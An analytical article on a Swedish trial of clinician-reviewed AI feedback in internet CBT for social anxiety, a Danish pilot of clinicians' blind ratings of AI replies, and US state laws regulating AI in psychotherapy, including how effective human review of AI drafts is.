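In a Swedish trial that began recruiting in August 2025, a licensed psychologist read every AI message before it reached the client, whereas Therabot's staff could correct a bad reply only after the user had seen it. The AI also did less than Therabot. It wrote the weekly feedback in an established nine-week programme for social anxiety, an intense fear of being judged by other people, and clients could not chat with it.

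Jón Ingi Hlynsson, Gerhard Andersson and Per Carlbring published the results in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* in October 2026. Clients improved by similar amounts with AI and human feedback, but the trial was too small to show that AI feedback was no worse. Clients who got no feedback also improved about as much, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

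### How a draft reached the client

The trial ran on Iterapi, where a therapist checks each AI draft before it returns to the platform. The language model runs on a separate server with no connection to clients' records and receives only data that staff have stripped of identifying details. Vlaescu and colleagues call this a "compartmentalised architecture".

The trial's separate server was a virtual one in Sweden, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It did not store the text, and OpenAI, whose models generated the drafts, did not use the text for training. The researchers also withheld details such as age and gender from the model.

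The trial report and the registry entry differ on what the model did receive. According to the report, it got only specific homework answers. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), lists the manual for the current module, the client's weekly anxiety scores, and the history of messages and homework. This week's homework alone wouldn't show that a client has put off the same phone call three weeks in a row. But a longer history also makes her easier to recognise, even without her name, because it can include details such as a speech she gave at her sister's wedding.

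The psychologist checked each draft for accuracy, appropriateness and therapeutic relevance. Messages were about 200 to 350 words long, so reading one would take a minute and a half at most, plus the time to read the client's exercise. The researchers did not report how long the checks took. This is an important gap because saving therapists' time was a main reason for the project, according to Stockholm University's public project page, *The CHAI Study*.

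The researchers used a model they call o4 for the first weeks of the trial and GPT-5.1 after that, so the results are an average over two models. Review before sending has a clear advantage when the model changes. The Stockholm psychologist read everything GPT-5.1 wrote from its first day. In contrast, when Cass changed how Tessa produced its answers, no eating disorder specialist tried the new version before users did.

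### AI components and AI-driven therapy

Vlaescu and colleagues distinguish "AI components", which do particular jobs within a treatment under human supervision, from "AI-driven therapy", in which an AI system conducts the therapy on its own. Iterapi uses AI components, and its first AI feature sorted therapists' messages into categories, such as feedback on a worksheet or an answer to a technical question, so researchers could later train models on the messages.

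They argue for components because a service can add them gradually as evidence accumulates. They worry that a standalone chatbot may respond badly when a client deteriorates or depart from the treatment's principles. They also cite Woebot's closure, which they attribute partly to regulatory uncertainty, as a warning against moving faster than the evidence and rules allow.

The distinction is useful for planning because if AI drafts turn out to be poor, therapists can go back to writing the feedback themselves and the programme continues, whereas a service built around a chatbot can't continue without it. But the distinction also combines how much of the treatment AI delivers with whether a person checks it, and these can vary separately. Staff read all of the conversations that Therabot conducted, while nobody checks the arithmetic when Iterapi automatically calculates a depression score,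 which is a tiny component of the treatment.

The Stockholm trial is close to the boundary between AI as a component of treatment and AI guiding clients on its own. AI wrote all the feedback that 88 clients were due to receive, and the psychologist changed none of it. The AI still counts as a component because people had written the modules and the psychologist could have stopped any message. If the psychologist's check became a formality, the AI would be guiding clients on its own, even if it were still described as a component.

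### The six groups

Of 366 people who completed screening, 263 qualified, and the platform assigned them at random to six groups. Across four of the groups, the researchers varied both who wrote the feedback and whom they named as its author.

| Actual author | Stated author | People | Average guess after treatment (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
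| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| Nobody (self-help) | None | 44 | Not applicable |
| Nobody (waiting list) | None | 43 | Not applicable |

Everyone except the waiting-list group worked through the same nine modules, which included testing anxious predictions and gradually facing feared situations. The self-help group got no written feedback. People on the waiting list could start treatment after nine weeks.

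Ten psychology students in their final semester of clinical training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. The trial therefore compared AI mainly with trainees, which is a fair comparison for a service that employs students as guides but less fair for one with experienced therapists. The students and psychologists knew that some clients would think AI had written their feedback, but not which clients.

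### How AI feedback compared with human feedback

The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. The average score was about 40 before treatment. Among clients who completed the questionnaire after treatment, the average was 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback.

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations. Scores before treatment had a standard deviation of 11.07, so the margin was 0.30 × 11.07 = 3.32 points.

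In the main analysis, clients with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse (d = 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. To show non-inferiority, the trial had to rule out a disadvantage of 3.32 points or more. The interval extends past that margin and also includes zero, so the trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior or that it was worse.

The difference of 1.15 points is much smaller than the 4.0-point gap between the two averages above, partly because the clients who stayed to the end with human feedback had started with lower scores. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to 3.12 points (95% confidence interval from 1.24 better to 7.48 worse). The main analysis also uses the weekly scores of people who later stopped answering. This is usually the better method, but it assumes that their earlier answers are enough to account for how they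 would have scored at the end. Only 48 of the 88 people in each feedback condition answered after treatment, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. Since the numbers were equal, though, there is no sign that AI feedback drove people away.

A Bayesian analysis gave a 79% probability that the difference was less than 3.32 points in either direction, about 17% that AI feedback was worse by more than that, and 4% that it was better by more than that. So there was roughly an 83% chance that AI feedback was not meaningfully worse, whereas the non-inferiority test required closer to 97.5%. An administrator choosing between AI feedback now and a six-month wait might reasonably act on 83%, but it is too low to settle the scientific question.

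The trial was also unlikely to show non-inferiority, even if AI and human feedback were equally effective. According to ISRCTN, the researchers planned to enrol 480 people, which they expected to give more than an 85% chance of showing non-inferiority. After stopping early, they put the chance at 50% to 60%. The width of the final interval implies a chance of only about 28% if the two kinds of feedback were equally effective, because the observed result would have had to favour AI feedback by about 1.4 points. With the same dropout, even the planned sample would have given slightly less than a 50% chance. An 80% chance would have required about 360 people for each kind of feedback.

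### Why the self-help group weakens the comparison

The treatment worked well. After nine weeks, people in the five treatment groups scored 13.64 points lower than those on the waiting list (d = 1.23), whose average had barely moved. But adding written feedback had no detectable benefit. Clients who got it ended 0.96 points worse than the self-help group (d = 0.09), with a 95% confidence interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse.

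Comparing symptom scores under AI and human feedback is informative only if feedback affects symptoms. If it had no effect in this trial, the scores would have been the same however badly the AI wrote. Statisticians call a trial's ability to detect differences in how well treatments work assay sensitivity, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure their trial had it.

The margin makes the problem worse. When planning the trial, the researchers expected feedback from a human guide to improve on self-help by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5.1 points. With a margin of 0.30, even a clear pass would have been compatible with AI feedback that lost about two-thirds of that benefit.

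These results still do not show that feedback is useless. Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group answered after treatment, and those who were doing badly may have been more likely to drop out. The confidence interval also includes a moderate benefit of feedback, though the expected 5.1 points lies just outside it. Earlier research usually found some advantage for guidance, and for depression it was clearest when clients had no contact with a person before treatment. Participants in this trial seem to have had no such contact, since the researchers screened them by questionnaire and sent their decisions by text message on the platform.

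Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) said in its headline that social anxiety had improved "almost equally regardless of who provided the support". That is accurate, but people who received no written support also improved about equally. Press coverage was fairly cautious about the larger claim that AI can replace psychologists. Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI缓解社交焦虑效果接近治疗师*, a news report in Chinese, included the researchers' warning that the study does not show this, and mentioned their plan for a larger trial.

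### What clients expected and believed

Before randomisation, 349 people rated the credibility of the treatment twice, once imagining feedback from a human and once imagining feedback from AI. The human version scored 35.0 on average and the AI version 30.0. The human version seemed more credible to 74% of people, and the AI version to 14%.

Clients' low expectations of AI did not lead to detectably worse results. Those led to think AI wrote their feedback ended 0.73 points better than those led to think a human wrote it (95% confidence interval from 5.52 better to 4.06 worse). The stated author also had no detectable effect on the alliance, which clients rated weekly. The researchers suggest that the main barrier to AI feedback may be what people expect of it rather than how well it works.

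That suggestion goes further than the evidence. The trial did not establish that the outcomes were equivalent, and people who would refuse AI feedback had little reason to join a study whose advertisements mentioned it. If the feedback had little effect in this trial, participants' beliefs about who wrote it were also unlikely to affect outcomes much.

The false labels were also not very convincing. Clients told that a human wrote their feedback gave an average guess of 46.5 on the 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 for those told it was AI. People who got human feedback with a truthful label averaged 58.3, barely on the human side of the midpoint. The researchers asked for these guesses only once, after treatment, so people may have believed the labels more at the start. Still, if the average guesses are a fair guide, the trial tested a small shift in belief, so it provides little evidence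 about how a client would react if she were certain that her therapist wrote to her and then learned that AI did.

The doubt is reasonable because, before enrolling, participants read in Iterapi's *Forskningspersonsinformation för forskningsstudien*, the trial's information sheet, that 33% of them would get misleading information about who wrote their feedback. The 33% is a share of all participants, including the self-help and waiting-list groups, which got no feedback. Of the 176 people due to get feedback, 87 got a false label. Anyone who worked this out from the list of groups would have known that a label was about as likely to be false as true.

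According to the same sheet, the research team would review all AI feedback before sending it, so clients who thought AI was writing to them had reason to think a person was checking the messages. The trial's findings on disclosure apply to AI messages that a person reviews, and clients might react differently to learning that nobody checks them.

A further analysis examined whether the alliance contributes to improvement. Among 86 clients with enough data, those who rated the alliance higher in one phase of treatment tended to have slightly lower anxiety in the next, while lower anxiety did not predict a better alliance. This fits the idea that the relationship matters even when the contact is a weekly message, but the researchers say the effect would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

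### Negative effects and suicidal thoughts

Clients reported an average of 4.4 of the questionnaire's 20 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback. The difference of 0.69 could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.60 fewer to 1.98 more). Almost half of all respondents reported more anxiety, which is common in treatments in which people face what they fear. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment.

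Eleven people, or 9.8% of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts. The researchers had screened out anyone at significant risk of suicide at the start, which suggests that initial screening isn't enough. The published results do not show how many of the 11 received AI feedback.

The weekly questionnaires would not have detected these thoughts, because during treatment clients filled in only a two-question version of the PHQ-9, which covers low mood and loss of interest but omits the question about suicide. The weekly answers therefore could not have triggered Iterapi's automatic alert for suicidal answers. Unless a client sought help, staff could learn of the danger only by reading what she wrote in her exercises or messages.

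### Late registration, the early stop and competing interests

The researchers registered the trial on 9 April 2026, about seven months after enrolment began. Readers therefore have to trust that the researchers chose the main outcome and margin before seeing any results, which prospective registration would have let them check. The information sheet shows that the basic design was in place earlier, because it describes all six groups, but it does not mention the margin.

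At registration, the researchers expected to recruit until 30 May, but screening ended in April, with 263 of the planned 480 people enrolled. They do not explain why they stopped early. If the reason was practical, such as students finishing their training, the smaller sample made the result less precise but should not have biased it. Stopping because of how the results looked would be a more serious problem, but there is no sign that this happened.

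Carlbring declared that he had received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. He and Andersson also edit *Internet Interventions*, the journal that published the trial, but another editor handled the paper and neither had access to information about its peer review. The trial received no specific outside grant.

These interests are a reason to read the interpretation carefully, particularly the suggestion that expectations are the barrier. But the researchers reported the failed non-inferiority test in their abstract and discussed the awkward self-help result at length. They would probably have played down both if they had wanted to promote AI regardless of the evidence. An independent, prospectively registered replication would do more to resolve these doubts than further scrutiny of their motives.

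### Deceiving clients to study disclosure

The trial studied honesty about AI by misleading clients because false labels let researchers separate the effect of AI's writing from the effect of knowing about it, as in some of the rating experiments. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the plan in March 2025. Participants agreed in advance that they might be misled, and the information sheet was unusually frank, using the Swedish word for "tricked". They could leave at any time without giving a reason. This is very different from a service that hides its use of AI from clients who never agreed to be misled.

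Still, advance consent does not remove every objection. People with social anxiety fear being judged, and some may have written more openly because they thought only software would read their exercises. In the group with human feedback and an AI label, a therapist read them every week. In the group with AI feedback and a human label, clients could become attached to a therapist who didn't exist. Both groups had agreed that they might be deceived, but people can't easily predict how they will feel about a particular deception.

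Consent also made the experiment a less informative test of belief. The more clearly researchers warn participants that labels may be false, the less participants will believe any label, including a true one. Hiding the possibility of deception would have produced stronger beliefs, but it would have been ethically much worse, and the Stockholm researchers were right to warn participants.

The debriefing was less satisfactory. Iterapi's information sheet promised that all participants would find out after six months which kind of feedback they had received. In the registry entry, the plain-language summary says that everyone with a false label is told the truth after treatment, but the technical description says they are debriefed "on demand". The researchers offered everyone a debriefing after treatment, and about 20% wanted to know. If the 87 people with false labels were no more curious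 than the others, about 70 of them remained misinformed.

The researchers may still keep the original promise, since the last participants will not reach the six-month point until around the end of 2026. Some people may sincerely prefer not to know, and a researcher shouldn't force the information on them. But a client who had no reason to doubt the label may not realise there is anything to find out. A simple remedy would be to tell everyone by default and let them decline in advance.

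Researchers could also study disclosure without making false statements. All clients could agree to go without knowing who wrote their feedback for a while. Those with AI feedback could then be randomly assigned to be told that AI wrote it, either at the start or at the end. Comparing the two groups would show what disclosure does in practice. Clients who aren't told will guess, so the test would compare clients who know with clients who wonder. Services face the same choice, however, because they can't lawfully or decently give clients the labels used in the Stockholm trial.

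### Why the psychologist changed nothing

The trial report covers the review in one short sentence: "In practice, no message was altered." At one message a week for nine weeks, the 88 people in the AI groups would have received at most about 800 messages, and fewer once people started dropping out. There are at least three possible reasons why none was edited.

The drafts may have been good. Therabot's staff made about one correction per 2,100 exchanges, and at that rate about two in three runs of 800 messages would contain no corrections. But staff corrected Therabot only when a mistake was worth contacting the user about. Changing a word in a draft is much easier, so a careful reviewer would probably make at least a few small improvements to tone or detail, even in good drafts.

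Alternatively, the review may have been lenient. Someone who has approved 200 sound drafts will probably read the next one less closely, which is how automation bias develops. A psychologist in a trial also has a reason to leave the text alone, because every edit blurs the comparison between AI and human writing. She may have been trying to stop dangerous messages rather than improve mediocre ones. The registry entry calls the drafts "candidate feedback", so she may also have rejected drafts and had the system write new ones instead of editing them. The researchers do not report how many drafts, if any, she rejected.

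The cases may also have been easy. The trial excluded people with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or another primary diagnosis, and 60% of participants had a university education. The programme is highly structured, so most messages would have been about a familiar exercise. Even so, the 11 reports of suicidal thoughts mean that some clients were struggling more than the entry criteria suggest.

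What a service should do next depends on which explanation is right. If the drafts were good, it could consider checking only a sample. If the review was lenient, it should improve the checking before relying on it. If the cases were easy, it could relax the review for similar clients but not for a general clinic. Recording the time spent on each draft, the number of rejections and a second reader's verdict would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

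The psychologist changed no words, so the clients read exactly what the model had written. The researchers rightly caution that their results apply to reviewed AI feedback and may not extend to AI working alone. But for average symptoms, the trial comes closer to a test of unreviewed AI writing than its design suggests, unless rejected drafts or the knowledge that someone was checking made a difference. It offers no such evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, because 800 messages are too few.

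### Clinicians' blind ratings of AI drafts

A Danish-led pilot helps answer whether the drafts were good or the review was lenient. Lamm and colleagues asked 54 psychologists and doctors to rate replies to clients in ICBT for functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. The clinicians read five invented client messages, each with one reply by a psychologist and one by AI, without knowing which was which.

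The AI was Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with openly available weights that ran on the researchers' own equipment. It received the message, a shortened treatment manual and basic facts about the client. The researchers used its first answer, whatever the quality. Four psychologists wrote the human replies and took a median of 18 minutes on each.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | AI | Human | Size of difference (d) |
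|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | 0.13 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | 0.42 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 | 0.24 |
| Following the treatment manual | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0.03 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, somewhat better than the Swedish clinicians who had guessed at chance level.

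Their written comments were less favourable to the AI than their scores. Many of the thirty who commented described the AI replies as polished but generic, only loosely connected to the client's message, and at times too empathetic. Some thought the replies did not challenge the client enough and could reinforce avoidance. Commenters found the human replies less tidy but more personal, with more concrete suggestions for next steps. People may comment mainly when they have a complaint, so the remarks could exaggerate the problem, but the weakness they describe matters a great deal in CBT.

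The study is too small to show how AI would perform in a clinic. Its five invented messages can't represent the range of clients, and they may have been easy to answer. The AI wrote in English, while a translator put the psychologists' Danish replies into English, which may have made them less fluent. The study also didn't assess safety separately or ask clients to rate the replies. However, a newer model with the client's full history would probably write less generic replies.

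For a service planning to have therapists approve drafts, the most useful result is the difference between the scores and the comments. An experienced clinician can give a draft 4 out of 5 even though it lets the client avoid what she most needs to practise. Such a draft would probably have passed the psychologist's check for accuracy, appropriateness and relevance in the Stockholm trial.

Lamm and colleagues suggest that therapists should be able to instruct the model instead of only receiving finished drafts, so that they keep using their own judgement. For example, a therapist might decide to use this week's message to push the client to make a phone call she has been putting off, and then ask the model for a draft that does so. This would take longer than clicking "approve". Lamm and colleagues also cite a study from general medicine in which AI drafts did not reduce the time clinicians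 spent on each message, so a service would need to measure whether the drafts still save time.

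## American state laws on AI in psychotherapy

American states license therapists, and since 2025 several have used this power to limit what AI can do in therapy. A clinic that copied the Stockholm trial's arrangement, with a psychologist approving every AI draft, would probably comply with Utah's new law and break Nevada's. In several other states, whether the clinic complied would depend on how a regulator interpreted a few words of the law.

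*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the five states that passed restrictions that year, after Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025. Utah also passed a law in 2025, but it allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

### Six laws compared

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter of state law created by House Bill 452, lets companies offer mental health chatbots if users get a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human. It also bars the companies from selling what users write. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), companies with detailed compliance policies get an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts behind it are true.

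The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is much stricter. Companies may not offer AI that is specifically programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. Clinicians may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, but not in direct patient care.

The other four states share terms that first appeared in the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054). "Administrative support" covers tasks like those on Nevada's list, and "supplementary support" covers work such as keeping records and tracking a client's progress. Neither includes "therapeutic communication". The act defines that term to include written feedback and emotional support, so it clearly covers the weekly message in ICBT.

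Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) and Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (S 2197, 2026) adapt these definitions. So does Maine's LD 2082, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 13 April. The table's entries for Maine follow a summary by the law firm Orrick.

| State | What the law bans | What a clinician must review | What clients must be told | Penalties | Exceptions |
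|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Selling users' messages; unlabelled advertising in chats | Nothing | That the chatbot is AI: before first use, after seven days away, and whenever they ask | Up to $2,500 per violation | Scripted exercises; software that only connects people with a therapist |
| Nevada | Offering AI as mental health care; clinicians' use of AI in direct care | The accuracy of AI-produced billing records and session notes | Nothing | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for clinicians | Self-help products that don't claim to offer care; none for research |
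| Illinois | Therapy without a licensed professional; AI that makes independent therapeutic decisions, communicates therapeutically with clients or detects emotions | Recommendations and treatment plans | AI's use and purpose, with consent, if a session is recorded or transcribed | Up to $10,000 per violation | Peer support, religious counselling and public self-help materials; none for research |
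| Colorado | Therapeutic communication by AI unless provider, AI and client interact in real time; presenting AI as equivalent to a therapist | Recommendations and treatment plans; output used for support tasks | At first contact, what the law stops AI from doing; AI's use and purpose, with consent, before it records a session | Professional discipline; consumer protection law for misleading claims | Research under an ethics board; training; wellness tools that don't treat disorders |
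| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional; independent therapeutic decisions and therapeutic communication by AI | Recommendations and treatment plans | AI's use, purpose and data handling, with consent, for recorded sessions | Unfair trade practice claims; professional discipline | Approved research; AI treatments that federal health agencies authorise |
| Rhode Island | Therapy without a licensed professional; AI that determines recommendations or plans; AI contact with clients outside an established treatment relationship | No approval rule, but the provider keeps "reasonable therapeutic oversight" | AI's use and purpose, with consent, for some uses | Stated only for breaches of confidentiality; a state office can investigate | Research, federally cleared tools, peer support and self-help materials |

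The Illinois and Rhode Island laws exempt peer support, so an experiment like Koko's would probably fall outside both, even though its messages would be sent without approval from anyone with clinical training.

Colorado exempts self-help, coaching and "therapeutic homework" if the tool doesn't treat a mental health disorder and carries a notice that it is no substitute for clinical care. A programme for social anxiety disorder can't use this exemption, but a course on coping with stress might, even if the same model writes very similar messages for both.

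### An approved weekly message under each law

Suppose a client planned to phone a friend, put it off and wrote in her exercise that she felt ashamed. An AI system drafts a reply that points out that the delay brought relief for one evening and suggests making the call on Wednesday. A licensed psychologist reads the exercise and the draft, approves the draft and sends it the next day. The interpretations below are based on each law's wording, and a regulator or court could disagree with them.

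Utah seems to permit a psychologist to send messages drafted by AI if she reads each one first. The state's chatbot rules cover only AI that holds conversations and produces unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight", and reading every message before it goes out is more than limited oversight. If she approved 100 drafts a minute, however, a regulator could argue that her oversight was limited and that the rules apply.

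**Nevada forbids clinicians from using AI to write therapeutic feedback.** They may not use AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative support. A clinic could argue that its psychologist provides the care and uses the AI only as a writing tool, but "in connection with" seems broad enough to include such tools. The company that supplied the system could also be penalized if it programmed the AI specifically to write therapeutic feedback.

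**Illinois probably forbids it, though the wording leaves some doubt.** The act lets professionals use AI "only" for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which can involve therapeutic communication. In the clinic's favour, the act lets AI generate therapeutic recommendations if a licensed professional reviews and approves them, and the AI doesn't "directly interact" with the client, because the psychologist sends the message.

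One way to reconcile these provisions is for the AI to suggest to the psychologist that the client make the call on Wednesday, and for the psychologist to write the message. The definition of administrative support favours this reading because it allows AI to draft logistical messages only if they contain no therapeutic advice.

Illinois also bans AI from detecting "emotions or mental states", even with a clinician's approval. An AI draft that recognises the client's shame might break this ban. So might a classifier that searches clients' exercises for signs of suicidal intent, since intent is presumably a mental state. Read literally, the act could prevent a clinic from using software to find a client who scores 14 on the PHQ-9 but writes something alarming in an exercise about sleep. That would work against the law's purpose of protecting clients, and Illinois could avoid it by exempting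 tools that alert a clinician to danger.

Colorado's law is less clear-cut. It allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only if the provider, the AI and the client interact in real time. If drafting a message counts as interacting with the client, an AI-drafted message is unlawful, because an ICBT therapist and client are rarely online together. The clinic would then have to replace its weekly messages with live chats.

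If the psychologist is the one interacting, Colorado requires only that she review and approve any recommendation in the draft. This reading seems better because Colorado, unlike Illinois, does not limit clinicians to the two kinds of support and allows them to use AI in psychotherapy if they meet the real-time and approval conditions. The Colorado General Assembly also specified that reviewing an interaction afterward doesn't make it "synchronous". It aimed that sentence at chatbots whose conversations a clinician reads later, as with Therabot, not at drafts a clinician can still stop.

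Two sources describe Maine's law differently. According to Orrick, the law resembles the one in Illinois, limiting AI to the two kinds of support and requiring approval for recommendations. A comparison of state laws in the National Law Review (2026) instead groups Maine with Colorado, because both states let AI produce recommendations and treatment plans that a clinician approves. Neither source makes clear whether the psychologist may send the AI's wording to the client.

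**Rhode Island probably permits it with the client's consent.** AI may even communicate directly with a client if the client has consented and a licensed provider has agreed to treat her. The AI may not "determine" recommendations, and the act has no exception for those a clinician approves. But the psychologist would have a good argument that she determined what to recommend when she read the draft and agreed with it.

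Rhode Island may therefore allow an arrangement like Therabot's in ordinary care, while Colorado would restrict it to research. Illinois has no research exception, so even a carefully monitored trial could be at risk there. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption for research.

In Illinois, only a licensed professional can approve AI drafts, so the final-year students who guided most clients in the Swedish student programme would not qualify. Nevada's restrictions also apply to trainees.

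### Review as a substitute for disclosure

These laws are stricter about who may treat clients than about what clients must be told. In Illinois and Colorado, the duty to tell clients about AI applies when a session is recorded or transcribed, so it does not cover weekly written messages. Clients in Colorado must receive written information at first contact about what the law prohibits AI from doing, but the clinic does not have to tell them when AI has drafted a message.

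Utah requires a chatbot that nobody monitors to identify itself as AI, but this rule doesn't cover messages that a psychologist approves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) describes a separate disclosure duty for businesses that use generative AI to interact with consumers.

An existing California law requires clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to add a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed (summarised in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 903*, 2026).

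The exemption probably rests on the idea that a message becomes the provider's own once the provider has reviewed it. Many patients would disagree, since most respondents in Benda and colleagues' survey thought it important to be told about even a small role for AI. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to count a quick glance as a review, because they then don't have to mention AI.

Rhode Island has gone further towards general disclosure. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that a separate law on notifying patients about healthcare providers' use of AI took effect on 22 June 2026, the same day as the therapy law. An older consumer law in Maine requires businesses to notify people if a chatbot could mislead them into thinking they are dealing with a human. The Maine law fits a live chatbot better than an AI-drafted message that a therapist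 sends.

### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903, a bill to restrict AI in psychotherapy, in January 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August and the Senate approved the final version by 40 to 0 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

The bill would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and let clinicians use AI only for administrative and supplementary support. An earlier version banned AI from making therapeutic decisions, interacting with clients in therapy, detecting emotions and screening patients. In July, Padilla agreed to amendments that would allow these uses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. The psychologist's message would probably have been lawful under the amended bill, although the limit to supplementary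 support would have raised the same doubt as in Illinois.

Supporters included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists. They argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and accountability and can't reliably recognise a crisis. They wanted every client to have a licensed therapist who answers to a state board. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, supported the bill on condition that legislators amend it, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

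The state's hospital and medical associations replied that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI. They worried more about tools that screen patients and direct them to suitable care. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told CalMatters (in a story carried by WTOP) that the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of such tools while every county was short of behavioural health workers.

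Newsom's reason for the veto was close to Boykin's. As quoted in the National Law Review, he objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He also considered the bill too broad, but he supported the idea of guardrails and invited a narrower version.

The objection has some force for ICBT, where a service may screen hundreds of people with questionnaires and approving every result would take time that clinicians could spend on treatment. But screening also determines who gets no treatment, and a mistake there can be more serious than a clumsy weekly message. For instance, the Stockholm researchers excluded people at significant risk of suicide, and a person wrongly accepted or turned away might not get urgent help. A narrower bill could let software accept people with mild symptoms but require a clinician to check before the software turns anyone away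 or places someone with a worrying answer in a self-guided programme.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars health facilities, with limited exceptions, from using AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) adds that licensed providers must keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs care. The psychologist in the example could comply by reading the exercise and deciding for herself whether Wednesday's call is a good idea. If she read only the draft, she would find it harder to defend her judgement as independent.

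Padilla has promised to reintroduce his bill. The next legislative session opens on 7 December 2026, so he could do so within days.

### Enforcement and federal pressure

Utah's law took effect in May 2025 and Colorado's in August 2026, according to a National Law Review (2026) article on the Colorado law. How well these laws deter violations will depend partly on how regulators count them. Illinois can fine a clinic up to $10,000 per violation, but its act does not specify whether each unlawful message is a separate violation. If it is, nine such messages to a single client could bring fines of up to $90,000.

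Rhode Island's act specifies a penalty for breaches of confidentiality but not for letting AI make therapeutic decisions. The state's health office can still investigate and write further rules.

A dispute in California shows how hard it is to enforce a review requirement. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which backed SB 903, complained to state regulators about an online tool that Kaiser Permanente uses to screen people for anxiety and depression. The tool recommends care immediately after a patient answers a questionnaire, so the union argues that a licensed professional is unlikely to be reviewing the answers. Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients" or make clinical decisions. Regulators were investigating the complaint when WTOP carried the story in summer 2026.

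The union had to infer the lack of review from the tool's speed because outsiders can't see how the tool works. A clinic that approved AI messages would have better evidence of review if it recorded when the psychologist opened each exercise and draft and when she approved the draft. None of the five laws whose full text is discussed here requires such a record.

The federal government prefers fewer state rules on AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". In late September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

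An executive order can't repeal a state law. Overriding these statutes would take an act of Congress, a conflicting rule from a federal agency with the authority to issue one, or a court decision striking them down. The therapy laws may be harder to displace than general AI rules because they rest largely on the states' long-standing power to license professionals. Some members of Congress also want more regulation, and the National Law Review mentions pending federal bills that would stop health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician.

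### Ben Green's criticism of oversight mandates

A law that requires a clinician's approval protects clients only if clinicians notice bad drafts. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the checking that the rules assign to them. They may accept the software's errors or overrule its correct output.

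Green's larger concern is that a rule requiring human oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and that the person assigned to check it may take the blame when it fails. He argues that before adopting an algorithm, institutions should justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Laws in Illinois and Colorado require "review and approval" without defining either word. A psychologist who read only the AI's draft, or who approved 200 drafts in an hour, could claim to have complied, and her clients would have no way of knowing how little she had reviewed.

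If 50 of a service's AI drafts each year are dangerous and a reviewer catches 60% of them, 20 would reach clients instead of 50. But if the service switches to a cheaper model because it has a reviewer, and that model writes three times as many dangerous drafts, 60 would reach clients. That is more than the 50 that would have reached them with the better model and no reviewer.

Some legislators have tried not to put all the blame on the clinician. Colorado's act does not make therapists liable for defects caused by the AI's developer or the company deploying it, and Rhode Island's does not hold them responsible for a vendor's algorithms or outputs. SB 903 would have made employers responsible for the lawful use of AI that they told their therapists to use. By contrast, Illinois gives the professional "full responsibility" for all the system's outputs, which is hard on a therapist whose employer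 chose the system and set her workload.

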